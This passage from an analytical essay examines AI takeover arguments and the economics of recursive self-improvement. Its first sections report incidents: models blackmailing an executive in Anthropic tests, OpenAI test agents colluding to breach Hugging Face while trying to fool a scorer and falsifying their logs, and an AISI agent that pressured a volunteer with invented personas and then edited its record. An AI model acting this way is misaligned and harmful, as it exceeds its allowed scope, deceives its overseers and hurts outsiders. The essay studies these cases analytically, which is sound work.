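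The percentages are weak evidence of how often this would happen in a real office. Anthropic had repeatedly rewritten the prompts to make two of its own models misbehave. It also ruled out the ethical alternatives by specifying that other employees had already failed to change the executive's mind and that the board was out of reach. At the time, Anthropic knew of no such case in real use. In an even more contrived version, the model could cancel an emergency alert and leave the executive to die, and most of the models Anthropic reported on did so in some runs.

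The models might also have been playing a part in what they took for a story. To look into this, Anthropic asked Opus 4 to decide first whether it was in a test. In 500 runs, it wrote that the situation was real about a fifth of the time, and it blackmailed the executive in 55% of those cases. When it wrote that it was in a test, it did so in 6.5% of cases. This suggests it wasn't just playing a part, since it should then have blackmailed more often when it thought it was in a test. Anthropic acknowledges that the model's statements may not reflect what it believed. If they do, tests of this kind make models look better behaved than they are.

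### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing did real damage outside the test. OpenAI was running tens of thousands of them on ExploitGym, which measures skill at breaking into software, and intended each to work in isolation. Many instead worked together and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

Two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and the chief scientist of the safety group Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating. They counted about 1,200 agents that had found one another on an improvised message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files there (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). About 700 of them joined the attack. About 95% of the agents involved were copies of a research model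 that OpenAI did not intend to release, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available.

Perhaps 30% to 40% of ExploitGym's targets cannot be broken into by the required method, and agents assigned one of these targets began looking for ways to cheat. Within hours they had worked out how to produce the right answers. But they also believed that an automatic scorer would read the record of their work and fail any agent that had not used the required method, so they looked for clues at Hugging Face about how the scorer worked. An AI-assisted review of 100 agents that joined the effort in its busiest hour found that 97 were interested in the scorer. It was the main motive for around 60%, while roughly 30% mainly wanted solutions or records of other attempts. As far as the investigators could tell, the agents were mistaken about the scorer. OpenAI's scorer did not read the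 records, and the agents could have had a perfect score by submitting the answers they already had.

The agents often wrote that the attack was outside their task, but nearly all of them went ahead. One reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." But another agent called the activity malicious and stayed out of it. One proposed emailing a researcher to ask for access to a dataset, then dropped the idea after another agent vetoed it as manipulation of a real person. A few considered telling a human what was happening, but Wijk and colleagues found none that did.

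Early on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment, probably because an outside process ended their runs. Hugging Face locked out the rest the next day. According to UC Today, Hugging Face said the intrusion had affected a limited set of internal datasets, credentials and infrastructure, and that it had found no tampering with its public models.

This account of the agents' motives is the best available, but it has weaknesses. OpenAI limited the scope of the investigation and had not preserved about 10% of the logs, which Fortune's *OpenAI's reports on its AI agents' attack on Hugging Face* (2026) criticised. The material was far too long for three people to read, so Wijk and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol analyse most of it. Copies of the same model had taken part in the attack, and they say they cannot rule out that it misled them. The agents had also learned to falsify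 parts of the record of their own actions. About 7% of the transcripts contained small falsifications, all apparently trial runs.

### Other tests that reached the outside world

Two weeks after the attack, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found that agents in one of its own evaluations had been acting against real people. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a cybersecurity challenge that the institute ran 122 times with seven models. In 10 of those runs, the agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in 9 of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took two, in 1 of its 35 runs. The other five models took none in 44 runs.

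In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to pressure a volunteer into accepting it. When someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The volunteer refused the code, and AISI has found no resulting real-world harm. Its staff ended all the runs within an hour of the first alert.

AISI concluded that the agent did all this to solve the challenge. It also blamed its own test design. It had deliberately left the internet open and switched off the developers' safety filters, it had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone, and in a number of runs a faulty prompt made the agent believe that no legitimate solution existed. The faulty prompt cannot be the whole explanation, because the agent behaved the same way in some runs where it had everything it needed to solve the task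 properly. AISI could not establish when the agent understood that its actions were real. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* notes that these agents, unlike OpenAI's, did not break out of anything.

Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported that a second testing organisation had found similar cases in the same month. Anthropic had already made its own disclosure by then. Anadolu Agency reported in July that Claude models had breached three organisations during misconfigured evaluations.

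### Survival, zeal or a badly built test

Of the possible explanations, a drive to survive accounts for the least of this behaviour. The strongest evidence for it is Opus 4's 86% blackmail rate when the only threat was replacement by a better model with the same priorities. Some models in that version of the test wrote that self-preservation was critical. Anthropic suspected a mixture of causes, including bad reasoning about the company's interests and distrust of the set-up. The DeepMind result is evidence against a survival drive, because models that were told they would be wiped stopped resisting. The Hugging Face agents are further evidence against it. Several ran experiments that were likely to wreck their own attempt so that the others could learn something, and one agreed to a test after another agent had asked whether it accepted "permadeath". Some of these agents thought their own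 score was already lost, so they had little reason to keep running, but others knowingly risked a task they could still have passed.

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in *Import AI 471* that the agents' communication and selflessness had sharply raised his worry about people losing a conflict with machines (Clark, 2026). Selfishness would have alarmed him less, and he has a point. A thousand agents that each cared only about their own survival would have trouble cooperating, and these had little.

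The agents also showed no wish to rule over people. About two thirds of the 100 agents in the review had a broader interest in getting credentials or shared infrastructure, but as a means of cheating.

Overzealous pursuit of the task fits the evidence much better. The security expert Bruce Schneier calls this "genie behavior" and applied the term to the AISI case in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (2026). Alan Woodward, a computer scientist, told Scientific American that the agent at Hugging Face was not really "running amok". Overzealousness also accounts for the programming agents that tried to finish a fix before stopping.

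ExploitGym's instructions required a particular method and warned that any other would fail. The agents knew this but put enormous effort into getting around the requirement. They pursued a passing score rather than the task OpenAI had set, and some also worked for the other agents with no benefit to their own score. That makes them misaligned in the ordinary sense, even though a passing score is not a sinister goal. One researcher at OpenAI suggested that training had taught the agents to collaborate in certain cases and that this had carried over. The investigators did not have the scope to check this.

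In *Are we in the AI 'singularity'?* (2026), Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter of the University of Sydney blame the people in charge, calling the case "a gross failure of security governance". They argue that talk of an agent "going rogue" excuses OpenAI's engineering. They say the models have no goals of their own and simply optimised for the test they had been given. Ann Dooms, a professor at VUB in Brussels, has also criticised accounts that describe the agents as a series of civilisations.

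Riemer and Peter are right about the governance. OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents trained to break into things, gave many of them impossible tasks, and relied on isolation that failed. However, poor security explains only how the agents got out. It does not explain why they tried, or why they carried on after writing that they should not. Riemer and Peter published on 31 July, almost four weeks before the investigators' report, which does not fit well with the idea that the models acted only on goals people had given them. No person told them to help the message board. The requests for help reached each agent as text from outside, so the agents need not have had lasting goals of their own. But an agent that will take up a goal from another agent's message is not much easier to control than one that had the goal all along.

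Role-play is the hardest explanation to rule out, particularly for the AISI runs, where the agent may have treated the volunteer as a character in the exercise. Even if it did, the effect on the volunteer would be the same.

### How much human resistance the agents met

None of these systems overcame a serious attempt to stop it. *The Law of Stop* points out that a model's output takes effect only when the surrounding program carries it out, and whoever runs that program can end it without the model's cooperation. The stop requests in *ShutdownMod* tested whether a model would stop itself. That is convenient for the operator and a useful safeguard when time is short, but the operator can still end the program if the model refuses. When people at AISI and Hugging Face intervened, ending the runs and revoking the credentials was enough. Wijk and colleagues quote some of the agents that Hugging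 Face locked out, including one that decided to wait for the service to recover and another that told the board its credential no longer worked.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus says in The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?* that people can still "perfectly well shut this stuff off" and that greed is the main reason they do not. He seems right that people can still shut off the systems of 2026. These cases therefore give some support to the third step of the takeover argument, resistance to correction, but almost none to the fourth, the means to prevail.

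These incidents are less reassuring about whether people will act in time. Agents at OpenAI were using a message board in June. On 6 July OpenAI switched to a fresh copy of the system that hosted the board, which erased the messages, and the next day the company approved restarting its experiments. By the evening of 8 July a new set of agents had built another board. Fortune asked why the company had not shut down the evaluation when it discovered the messaging. At AISI, the alert came from general security monitoring because nobody had set up anything to watch the agents as they worked, and the institute admits that in several cases only human vigilance made the difference between failure and success.

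Ajeya Cotra, one of the three investigators, gave her personal opinion separately in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (Cotra, 2026). She wrote that compared with the cheating known six months earlier, the incident felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". She thinks leading agents will probably be able to keep a hidden operation running inside an AI company within another six months. They could then bring newer models into the operation and weaken the company's monitoring, until the company had handed over so much of its work that the agents controlled it.

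The 50% is an intuition about distance rather than a measurement, and each of the later stages would need agents that can hide from people looking for them. The Hugging Face agents provide little evidence on whether agents can do this, because they hardly tried. They focused on deceiving an automatic scorer, and Wijk and colleagues found only rare and weak signs that they were trying to avoid human notice. Cotra thinks they could easily have done more to hide if they had needed to fool people.

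## Whether self-improvement would speed itself up

People could still shut down the agents that attacked Hugging Face. The first step of the takeover argument supposes machines far more capable than people, which would be harder to shut down. The best-known reason to expect such machines soon is that AI could take over the research that improves AI, and so improve faster and faster.

### Good's argument and the premise it leaves out

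*Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses even the cleverest person in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow, and that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make. He expected such a machine by 2000.

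The argument shows that the machine could design a better successor, but not how much better, or how much harder the next step would be. An explosion needs the further premise that each improvement adds enough research ability to overcome the extra difficulty of the next. Suppose that a machine designs a successor 10% more able than itself, which designs one 5% more able, followed by gains of 2.5%, 1.25% and so on. Every machine designs a better one, but none is more than about 21% more able than the first. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, later rightly framed the question as one about the growth rates of "cognitive reinvestment".

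The philosopher David Chalmers tried to supply the premise in *The Singularity* (2010). He divided the argument into three stages: AI as intelligent as an average person, AI more intelligent than any person, and AI as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse. To get from the second stage to the third, he relied on his "proportionality thesis", that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. As evidence, he compared Turing with an average person. He suggested that a relatively small difference in their capacity for design made the difference between designing a computer and designing nothing of importance.

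The AI researcher Drew McDermott objected that a series of ever-smaller gains reaches a limit, as in the illustration above. Chalmers replied in *The Singularity: A Reply* (2012) that his argument defines the series so that each machine exceeds the last by at least some fixed amount. This answers the formal objection but leaves open whether humans or machines will be able to build such a series.

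Chalmers claimed less than Good. He gave each of the later stages decades and allowed for "defeaters", such as a disaster, a lack of interest or a decision to prevent the research. He also accepted that physics sets a limit, though he thought human brains were probably not close to it. His conclusion is therefore compatible with people choosing to stop the process, a possibility that the last step of the takeover argument has to rule out.

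### Ideas that get harder to find

Thorstad (2024), who also criticised the theorem about power-seeking, makes the most thorough attack on the proportionality thesis in *Against the singularity hypothesis*. Thorstad points out that the Turing example covers a single moment at the very start of computing, when the easy discoveries had yet to be made, so it cannot show that the same returns would continue through many rounds of improvement. The example also treats intelligence as if it were skill at design, though many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was without being able to design a computer. Both criticisms succeed, and they leave the thesis with almost no support of its own.

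Thorstad begins his positive case by placing the burden of proof on defenders of the hypothesis that machine intelligence will grow at an accelerating rate until it exceeds human intelligence by several orders of magnitude. He thinks such an extraordinary claim needs extraordinary evidence. Rapid growth often levels off. A well-known 1960 model of world population, fitted to the accelerating growth of the time, implied an infinite number of people by 2026, but forecasters now expect the population to level off at about 11 billion.

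His strongest reason for expecting AI progress to level off too is that good ideas become harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a deep pond that is never restocked, where the fish near the surface go first and each later catch takes longer. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than forty drugs approved by the American regulator, but by the 2000s it led to fewer than one. The productivity of semiconductor research fell eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014. Replacing human researchers with machines would not remove the difficulty, because it comes from the problems themselves.

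A bottleneck could also limit the speedup. If nine tenths of a process can go arbitrarily fast but the last tenth cannot speed up, the whole process gets at most ten times faster. Thorstad adds that physical limits, including those on compute, will block some ways of improving.

His last reason is that huge increases in computing power have brought only modest gains in performance. The best circuits had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. In chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and the modelling of oil reservoirs, exponential growth in computing power came with only linear gains. This evidence is weaker than it sounds because it depends on the units used to measure performance. On chess's Elo scale, every 400 points multiply a player's expected odds against a given opponent by ten, so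 a steady climb in points is an exponential climb in odds. For self-improvement to speed itself up, a better AI has to do enough extra research, whatever scale people use to score it.

In the semiconductor example, transistor counts kept doubling for those four decades, even though each doubling took more research than the last, because companies kept hiring more researchers and spending more money. As Thorstad says, diminishing returns describe what a fixed amount of research achieves. If better AI also leads to more research, the outcome depends on whether that increase outweighs the diminishing returns. The takeover argument also doesn't need growth through several orders of magnitude. Its first step could still hold if the acceleration flattened out somewhat above the level of the best human researchers.

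### A growth equation

A simple equation shows how much depends on the balance between the two effects:

Ȧ = kA^r

Here A is the capability or efficiency of AI, and Ȧ is how fast it is rising. The constant k sets the overall pace, and the exponent r measures how strongly progress so far speeds up further progress. Dividing both sides by A gives the proportional growth rate, kA^(r−1). If r is below 1, this rate falls as A rises. If r is 1, the rate stays constant, as with money earning fixed interest. If r is above 1, the rate keeps rising, and progress accelerates without any outside help.

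The table shows the results for k = 1, with time in years and A = 1 at the start. The figures are illustrative and come only from the equation.

| r | A after 1 year | A after 1.9 years | Length of the first, second and third doublings, in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.25 | 3.8 | 0.83, 1.17, 1.66 |
| 1 | 2.72 | 6.7 | 0.69, 0.69, 0.69 |
| 1.5 | 4 | 400 | 0.59, 0.41, 0.29 |

With r = 0.5, A keeps rising forever, but each doubling takes about 41% longer than the one before. Each improvement helps with the next, but not enough to keep the doubling time constant. With r = 1.5, each doubling takes about 29% less time than the one before, so infinitely many doublings fit into two years. This is called singular growth, in which A reaches infinity at a finite date. Nothing real becomes infinite, so the equation must stop describing the world before that date, because some shortage or physical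 limit would have to slow growth.

After one year the three cases still look fairly similar. Exponents close to 1 are much harder to tell apart. With r = 0.9, A reaches 2.59 after a year, and with r = 1.1 it reaches 2.87, a gap that noise in real measurements of AI could easily hide. Yet in the first case the percentage growth rate keeps falling forever, while in the second A becomes infinite in year ten. A period of steady, roughly exponential progress is therefore weak evidence about whether r is above or below 1.

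### Where the exponent comes from

Economists did not invent this equation for AI. They study the growth of knowledge with a model that Charles Jones published in 1995, which Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, writes as:

Ȧ = δR^λ A^(1−β)

R is the amount of research effort, and δ is another constant that sets the pace. The exponent λ, between 0 and 1, accounts for duplicated effort. Doubling research effort doubles progress if λ is 1, but increases it by only 41% if λ is 0.5, because researchers pursue the same ideas at the same time. Copies of one AI model might duplicate one another's work more than human colleagues do, since they share the same training, though copies that exchange messages can also divide up a job.

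The other exponent, β, measures how quickly ideas get harder to find, the effect Thorstad illustrates with his fishing pond. With a fixed amount of research, the percentage growth rate of A is proportional to A^(−β). If β is 0.5, for example, each doubling of A cuts the growth rate by about 29%.

When all the researchers are human and their number stays the same, R is constant and the exponent on A is 1 − β. If β is positive, the exponent is less than 1 and progress slows. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that studies of industries from agriculture to semiconductors put the exponent well below 1, which is why steady progress in those industries has required more and more researchers.

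Now suppose that AI does all the research on a fixed stock of computers, and let A stand for its efficiency. If AI becomes twice as efficient, the same computers can do twice as much research, so R = cA for some constant c. Putting this into the Jones equation gives:

Ȧ = δ(cA)^λ A^(1−β) = δc^λ A^(1+λ−β)

This has the form kA^r, with k = δc^λ and r = 1 + λ − β. Acceleration sustains itself if and only if λ is greater than β, because each doubling of A multiplies the effect of research by 2^λ and the difficulty of the next gain by 2^β.

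If λ is 0.7 and β is 0.4, r is 1.3 and growth is singular. If λ is still 0.7 but β is 0.9, r is 0.8 and growth slows. Ideas get harder to find in both cases, so diminishing returns, Thorstad's strongest objection, do not refute an intelligence explosion on their own. Good's argument does not establish one either without values for λ and β, which have to be measured to tell whether r is above 1.

### How strong the feedback was in 2026

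The derivation assumes that AI does all the research, which it does not yet do. Cunningham and colleagues, nine economists, ask how strongly today's systems speed up the development of their successors. They focus on self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI progress keeps speeding up without growth in the number of human researchers or the amount of computing hardware. They avoid the term "recursive self-improvement" because people use it for everything from slight help to full automation, and they reserve "intelligence explosion" for growth that reaches infinity in finite time.

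AI self-improvement can be modeled as a loop in which better algorithms make AI more capable, more capable AI adds to the research effort, and more research effort produces better algorithms. Each link has an elasticity, the percentage by which one quantity rises when the previous one rises by 1%. In this model, the acceleration sustains itself if the three elasticities multiply to more than 1.

The link from research to better algorithms is about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. The economists measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results on many tests into one score. Past models suggest that a 1% rise in efficiency adds about 0.065 points, so an extra point takes roughly 15% more efficiency and, with the first link at about 1, roughly 15% more research. The loop therefore sustains itself if one more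 point raises research productivity by at least 15%. Claude Opus 4.8, for instance, scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching from 4.7 to 4.8 made its research at least 15% more productive.

Nobody has measured that productivity gain directly, and Cunningham and colleagues' estimate is very rough. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI helped engineers at all. In a 2026 survey, Anthropic's engineers said Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain spread over 16 points is about 9% a point, which falls short of 15%. The economists think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. In a separate METR survey, technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which would be only 2% to 4% a point by the same arithmetic.

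The 9% is an average over more than a year of progress, though, and Cunningham and colleagues think the return has been rising. Going from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers much more than going from GPT-1 to GPT-2 had. The recent return could therefore be above the threshold even if the average is below it. In an extreme case, if the first eight points had added nothing and the last eight had produced the whole fourfold gain, each of the last eight would have been worth 19%, or 9% if the true gain was only twofold. The estimate is decent evidence that acceleration was not sustaining itself on average between early 2025 and mid-2026, but poor evidence about what followed. Two of the economists, Tom Cunningham and Parker Whitfill, call the calibration "very loose" in a note for METR and say they cannot rule out a rapid and extended acceleration.

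A loop that passed the threshold might also fall back below it. Suppose that developing a model involves two necessary processes that cost the same, and that AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI made that process free, the total cost would fall only by half. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a growth spurt, a period of real acceleration that stalls once the other process makes up most of the cost. Some improvements also have a low limit. Software that already uses a chip at half its possible efficiency can double that efficiency only once.

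They expect the largest gains in work where a computer can check an answer quickly, such as mathematics and code optimisation. AI progress might then accelerate in improving algorithms but not in messier kinds of work. The first step of the takeover argument requires several abilities, but a narrow acceleration could plausibly produce a system that is excellent at breaking into computers, where success is easy to check, and much weaker at long-range planning or persuasion.

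### Two conditions for an explosion

Karthik Tadepalli, an economist at the research institute GovAI, thinks a single number is not enough to describe AI progress. In the standard model, enough weak researchers can replace any strong one. This implies that some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible, so he distinguishes capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, from efficiency, the amount of research that AI gets out of each unit of compute on the tasks it can do.

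An explosion in his model needs both efficiency and capability to rise, and the slower of the two limits the pace. If only efficiency rises, AI finishes its own tasks almost instantly, but research is still held up by the tasks people do. If only capability rises, AI takes on more tasks with the same computers, so each task gets less computing power and the total amount of research labour does not increase.

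Tadepalli uses "software intelligence explosion" to mean an acceleration that sustains itself with a fixed amount of compute and a fixed number of human researchers. In his model, this is equivalent to singular growth, and it happens only if two ratios, the efficiency returns and the capability returns, are both above 1.

The efficiency returns are the number of times efficiency doubles when total research effort doubles. Tadepalli estimates that efficiency has grown about 2.5-fold a year and research staff about 2.4-fold, which gives returns of 1.07, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 2.52. At 1.07, doubling research makes AI 2.1 times as efficient, slightly more than the twofold gain needed for the next doubling of research. By his count, all published central estimates lie between 0.8 and 4.

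Capability returns are harder to estimate because there is no public list of the tasks in AI research. Tadepalli starts from METR's time horizon, which is how long a task takes a skilled human when an AI has a 50% chance of completing it. The time horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023. From the lengths of METR's test tasks, he calculates that each doubling lets AI take over about 60% of the work that only people could do before. He counts only the 46% of the growth in the time horizon that he attributes to better software, because the rest came from more compute, which his model holds fixed. The result is capability returns of **3.45**, with an interval from 0.60 to 8.22. This relies on the large assumption that real AI research has much the same mix of long and short tasks as METR's tests.

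Because the inputs are uncertain, Tadepalli drew each of them at random from a plausible range, 200,000 times. An explosion occurred in 49% of the draws. In another 37%, capability rose fast enough but efficiency did not. The reverse happened in 7%, and both fell short in the remaining 7%. The 49% depends on the ranges, which he chose to cover the published evidence, and he warns that it is not the probability of an explosion.

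The more robust finding is that efficiency is probably the weaker of the two, as it was in 80% of the draws. It is also the quantity researchers know least about. One estimate, based on the falling cost of running AI models at a fixed level of performance, would by itself put the efficiency returns at about 1.4. Another, which counts only improvements that work equally well at every scale of training, would put them at about 0.1. Explosions occurred in none of the fifth of draws with the slowest growth in efficiency and in 85% of the fifth with the fastest.

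### What Tadepalli's returns do not measure

The figures 1.07 and 3.45 are returns, not values of the exponent r. Both the returns and r are above 1 when growth accelerates by itself, but their values generally differ. When efficiency is the weaker of the two and A stands for efficiency, the efficiency returns are λ/β, while r is 1 + λ − β. If β is 0.5, returns of 1.07 correspond to an r of only 1.035. In the growth equation with k = 1, A would take almost 29 years to reach infinity at that r, compared with two years at an r of 1.5. So some of the "explosions" in the 49% would be slow for a long time, and people living through them might see only steady progress for years.

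Tadepalli acknowledges that his model includes compute for running AI researchers but none for training new models or testing ideas, although he regards compute for testing ideas as one of the biggest potential bottlenecks. This omission makes an explosion look easier than it may be. Another omission he acknowledges makes one look harder than it may be. The model treats an AI with better judgement than any person about which research to pursue only as a more efficient worker on that task, so it leaves out an explosion driven by such judgement. The model also never reaches full automation, because some share of the work, however small, always remains for people. Finally, he had to combine growth rates from different periods. The figures for research staff mostly start in late 2022, while the main ones for the cost of running AI cover April 2024 to November 2025.

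His result is compatible with the finding by Cunningham and colleagues that the feedback is too weak, because the two calculations refer to different stages. Cunningham and colleagues ask whether AI is helping enough now, while people still do much of the research. Tadepalli's condition describes where the process is heading as AI takes on nearly all of it. The feedback could be too weak today and become strong enough later. The two results are also numerically close. Cunningham and colleagues put the return to research at about 1, so if AI did all the research and its output rose exactly in step with its efficiency, their model would be at the threshold, close to Tadepalli's 1.07.

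### What the laboratories report

AI companies can directly observe how much of their own research and development AI does. Tadepalli describes how Marina Favaro and Phillie Wright of Anthropic divided the company's model development work into 378 categories, weighted each by the staff time it took, and rated how far AI had automated it. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. People still supervised that work, and the company used its own models to make the ratings.

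Cunningham and colleagues collect several other figures:

- At Anthropic, the number of lines of code that each engineer added per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026.
- When Anthropic compared Claude's decisions about AI research with those of human researchers, its model Mythos Preview did better 64% of the time in April 2026. Claude models from 2025 had done better half the time.
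- OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute that went to running AI for internal coding had grown a hundredfold in six months.
- Leading models generally beat people who have between 8 and 40 hours to solve an optimisation problem, but they often fail at complex debugging.

These figures leave little doubt that AI is doing much more of the work, but they are weaker evidence of how fast AI itself is improving. Lines of code measure activity, and a hundredfold rise in the share of compute may have started from almost nothing. Despite these increases, the laboratories have found no sustained doubling in the pace of their progress.

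The two sets of findings are consistent. Suppose that the 26% of the work that Claude led took no time and everything else took as long as before. The whole would then go about 1.35 times as fast. To double the pace this way, AI would have to make half of the work instantaneous, and any wait for experiments or human decisions would raise the requirement further. This is Thorstad's point about bottlenecks, and it describes AI research well on the evidence so far.

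A faster pace would not prove that the acceleration was self-sustaining either. Staff numbers at the leading laboratories have been growing two- to threefold a year and the world's stock of AI chips about 3.3-fold, and both increases would speed up progress even if AI contributed nothing. The pace has not doubled despite these extra inputs, which is evidence against a strong feedback loop already at work. A weak loop could still exist, since its effects would be almost invisible at first, or a loop could start once AI leads most of the research instead of a quarter of it.

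Forecasters have mostly regarded a large acceleration as possible but unlikely. In a pilot study that METR published in August 2025, they estimated the chance that the growth rate of effective compute, which combines hardware with better algorithms, would triple by 2029. The median estimate was 20% among experts and 8% among superforecasters, who have strong records of prediction. They answered before most of the rise in AI-led research. In May 2026 Jack Clark of Anthropic gave a 60% chance that an AI system would be able to build its own successor autonomously by the end of 2028. Such a system would fit the description in Good's argument, but it would not establish the argument's missing premise.

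Better data could narrow the disagreement considerably. Tadepalli calculates that knowing the true growth of efficiency would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs in his model, compared with 24% for all his other inputs together. Cunningham and colleagues would also like the laboratories to disclose how they divide their research spending between people, experiments and running AI. They found no public figures for the amount spent on running AI.

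## How long each round of improvement takes

In the growth equation, every gain in AI speeds up research immediately. In practice, people or AI systems first have to run experiments, train the new model and sometimes build new chips, which takes time however fast the researchers think. A feedback loop could therefore sustain itself and still be slow.

### Kelly's objection to "thinkism"

In *Thinkism* (2008), a post on his blog The Technium, the technology writer Kevin Kelly criticised the idea that intelligence alone can solve problems, which he called "thinkism". He was responding to a scenario in which a new superhuman AI absorbs the internet's spare computing power within hours and solves protein folding a few hours later. It then emails orders to laboratories, and two days later it has the parts for a tiny machine that can build more advanced ones. Kelly objected that a cell's metabolism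 runs at its own speed, so an experiment on ageing can take years however clever the experimenter is. Physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider. A simulated cell can run faster than a real one, but someone still has to check the simulation against real cells.

Protein folding turned out to be a poor example for Kelly's side. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold has predicted more than 200 million protein structures, and *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates that laboratory methods would have needed 80 years to do what AlphaFold did in one year. But AlphaFold mainly predicts a protein's final shape, and drug developers still need experiments to learn other things about the protein.

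Kelly took most of his examples from biology and physics, where natural processes limit how fast experiments can go. Experiments in AI research run on computers, so his objection is weaker there, though researchers still often wait days for a result. He also accepted that a superhuman AI would speed science up, perhaps a great deal. His conclusion that "you can relax" doesn't follow, because an AI could become dangerous without making discoveries overnight.

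### Infinitely many rounds in a finite time

In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) works out how these delays affect the mathematics of self-improvement. He compares the process to a microphone that picks up sound from its own loudspeaker. If the two are 30 metres apart, the sound takes about a tenth of a second to reach the microphone, so the volume rises in steps too short for most people to notice. AI also improves in steps, but each step can last months or years.

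Let Aₙ be the capability of AI after n rounds of improvement, and let Tₙ be the time round n takes. Each round adds a finite amount of capability, so Aₙ is finite for every n. Singular growth, in which capability becomes infinite at a finite date, therefore requires infinitely many rounds before that date.

For example, if r = 2 and k = 1 in the growth equation, and A starts at 1, A reaches infinity after one year when gains feed back continuously. If gains feed back only once a year, A increases by its own square each year. It goes from 1 to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and, after five years, about 3.3 million. The percentage gain is larger every year, but A never becomes infinite.

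Ord proves that singular growth occurs if and only if two conditions hold. The first is the Zeno condition, which he names after the Greek philosopher's puzzles about infinitely many steps. Generation times have to shrink towards zero fast enough that all of them together add up to a finite time:

T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + … < ∞

The second is the boundlessness condition. The gains, written ΔA, have to add up to more than any limit, although each gain may be smaller than the last:

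ΔA₁ + ΔA₂ + ΔA₃ + … = ∞

Infinitely many rounds of improvement can fit into a finite time only if the rounds get shorter quickly enough. If the first round lasts a year and each later one takes half as long as the one before, they all fit into two years. But if the rounds last 1 year, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the first hundred take about 5.2 years, the first million take about 14.4, and the total grows without limit.

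A large gain in each round cannot make growth singular, meaning infinite in a finite time, if the rounds shorten too slowly. Ord gives two examples. In the first, round n lasts 1/n and multiplies A by 2^A, but the growth is not singular. In the second, round n lasts 1/n^1.01 and adds only 1/n to A, yet the growth is singular. If the unit of time is a year and A starts at 1, the first process reaches a number with 620 digits in just over two years. The second has by then reached about 3, and it takes roughly a century to become infinite. Whether growth is singular is therefore a poor guide to whether it is dangerous.

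The result does correct the standard models. In the growth equation, any growth faster than exponential is also singular, meaning that it reaches infinity in a finite time. When each round takes time, growth usually keeps accelerating without becoming singular. All the explosions in Tadepalli's model are singular, so any minimum generation time would prevent them from continuing to infinity. The model could still describe the earlier part of an acceleration.

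### Solomonoff's doublings, with and without a floor

The best-known example of shrinking generation times comes from the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff. In Ord's simplified version, AI does all the work of making computers faster, and the first doubling of their speed takes two years. The AI researchers then run twice as fast, so they finish the next doubling in one year, the one after that in six months, and so on:

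2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 4 years

At the end of year 4, computing speed is infinite.

Now suppose no doubling can take less than three months, perhaps because engineers need that long to make and test the new chips. The first four doublings take 24, 12, 6 and 3 months, so after 45 months computers are 16 times as fast as at the start. The fifth would have taken six weeks without this limit but takes three months, so after four years they are 32 times as fast. From then on, their speed doubles four times a year, which is a sixteenfold increase each year. The table gives the same calculation for other minimum times. All the figures are illustrations.

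| Shortest possible doubling | Speed at year 4 (start = 1) | Growth per year after that |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years, so no acceleration | 4 | 1.4-fold |
| 1 year | 8 | 2-fold |
| 3 months | 32 | 16-fold |
| 1 month | 64 | 4,096-fold |
| No minimum | Infinite | Not defined |

If each round of improvement takes at least some fixed minimum time, computers can't become infinitely fast in a finite time, but only a long minimum would keep progress close to the pace people are used to. With a minimum of three months, computers would become 512 times as fast within five years, compared with less than six times at the original rate. Anyone who argues that these delays would keep progress slow therefore has to show how long the rounds take, not just that they take some time.

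The example favors fast progress in other ways too. It assumes that each doubling takes the same amount of work, which has not been true of real chips. It also concerns speed, and thinking 32 times as fast does not make a researcher 32 times as intelligent.

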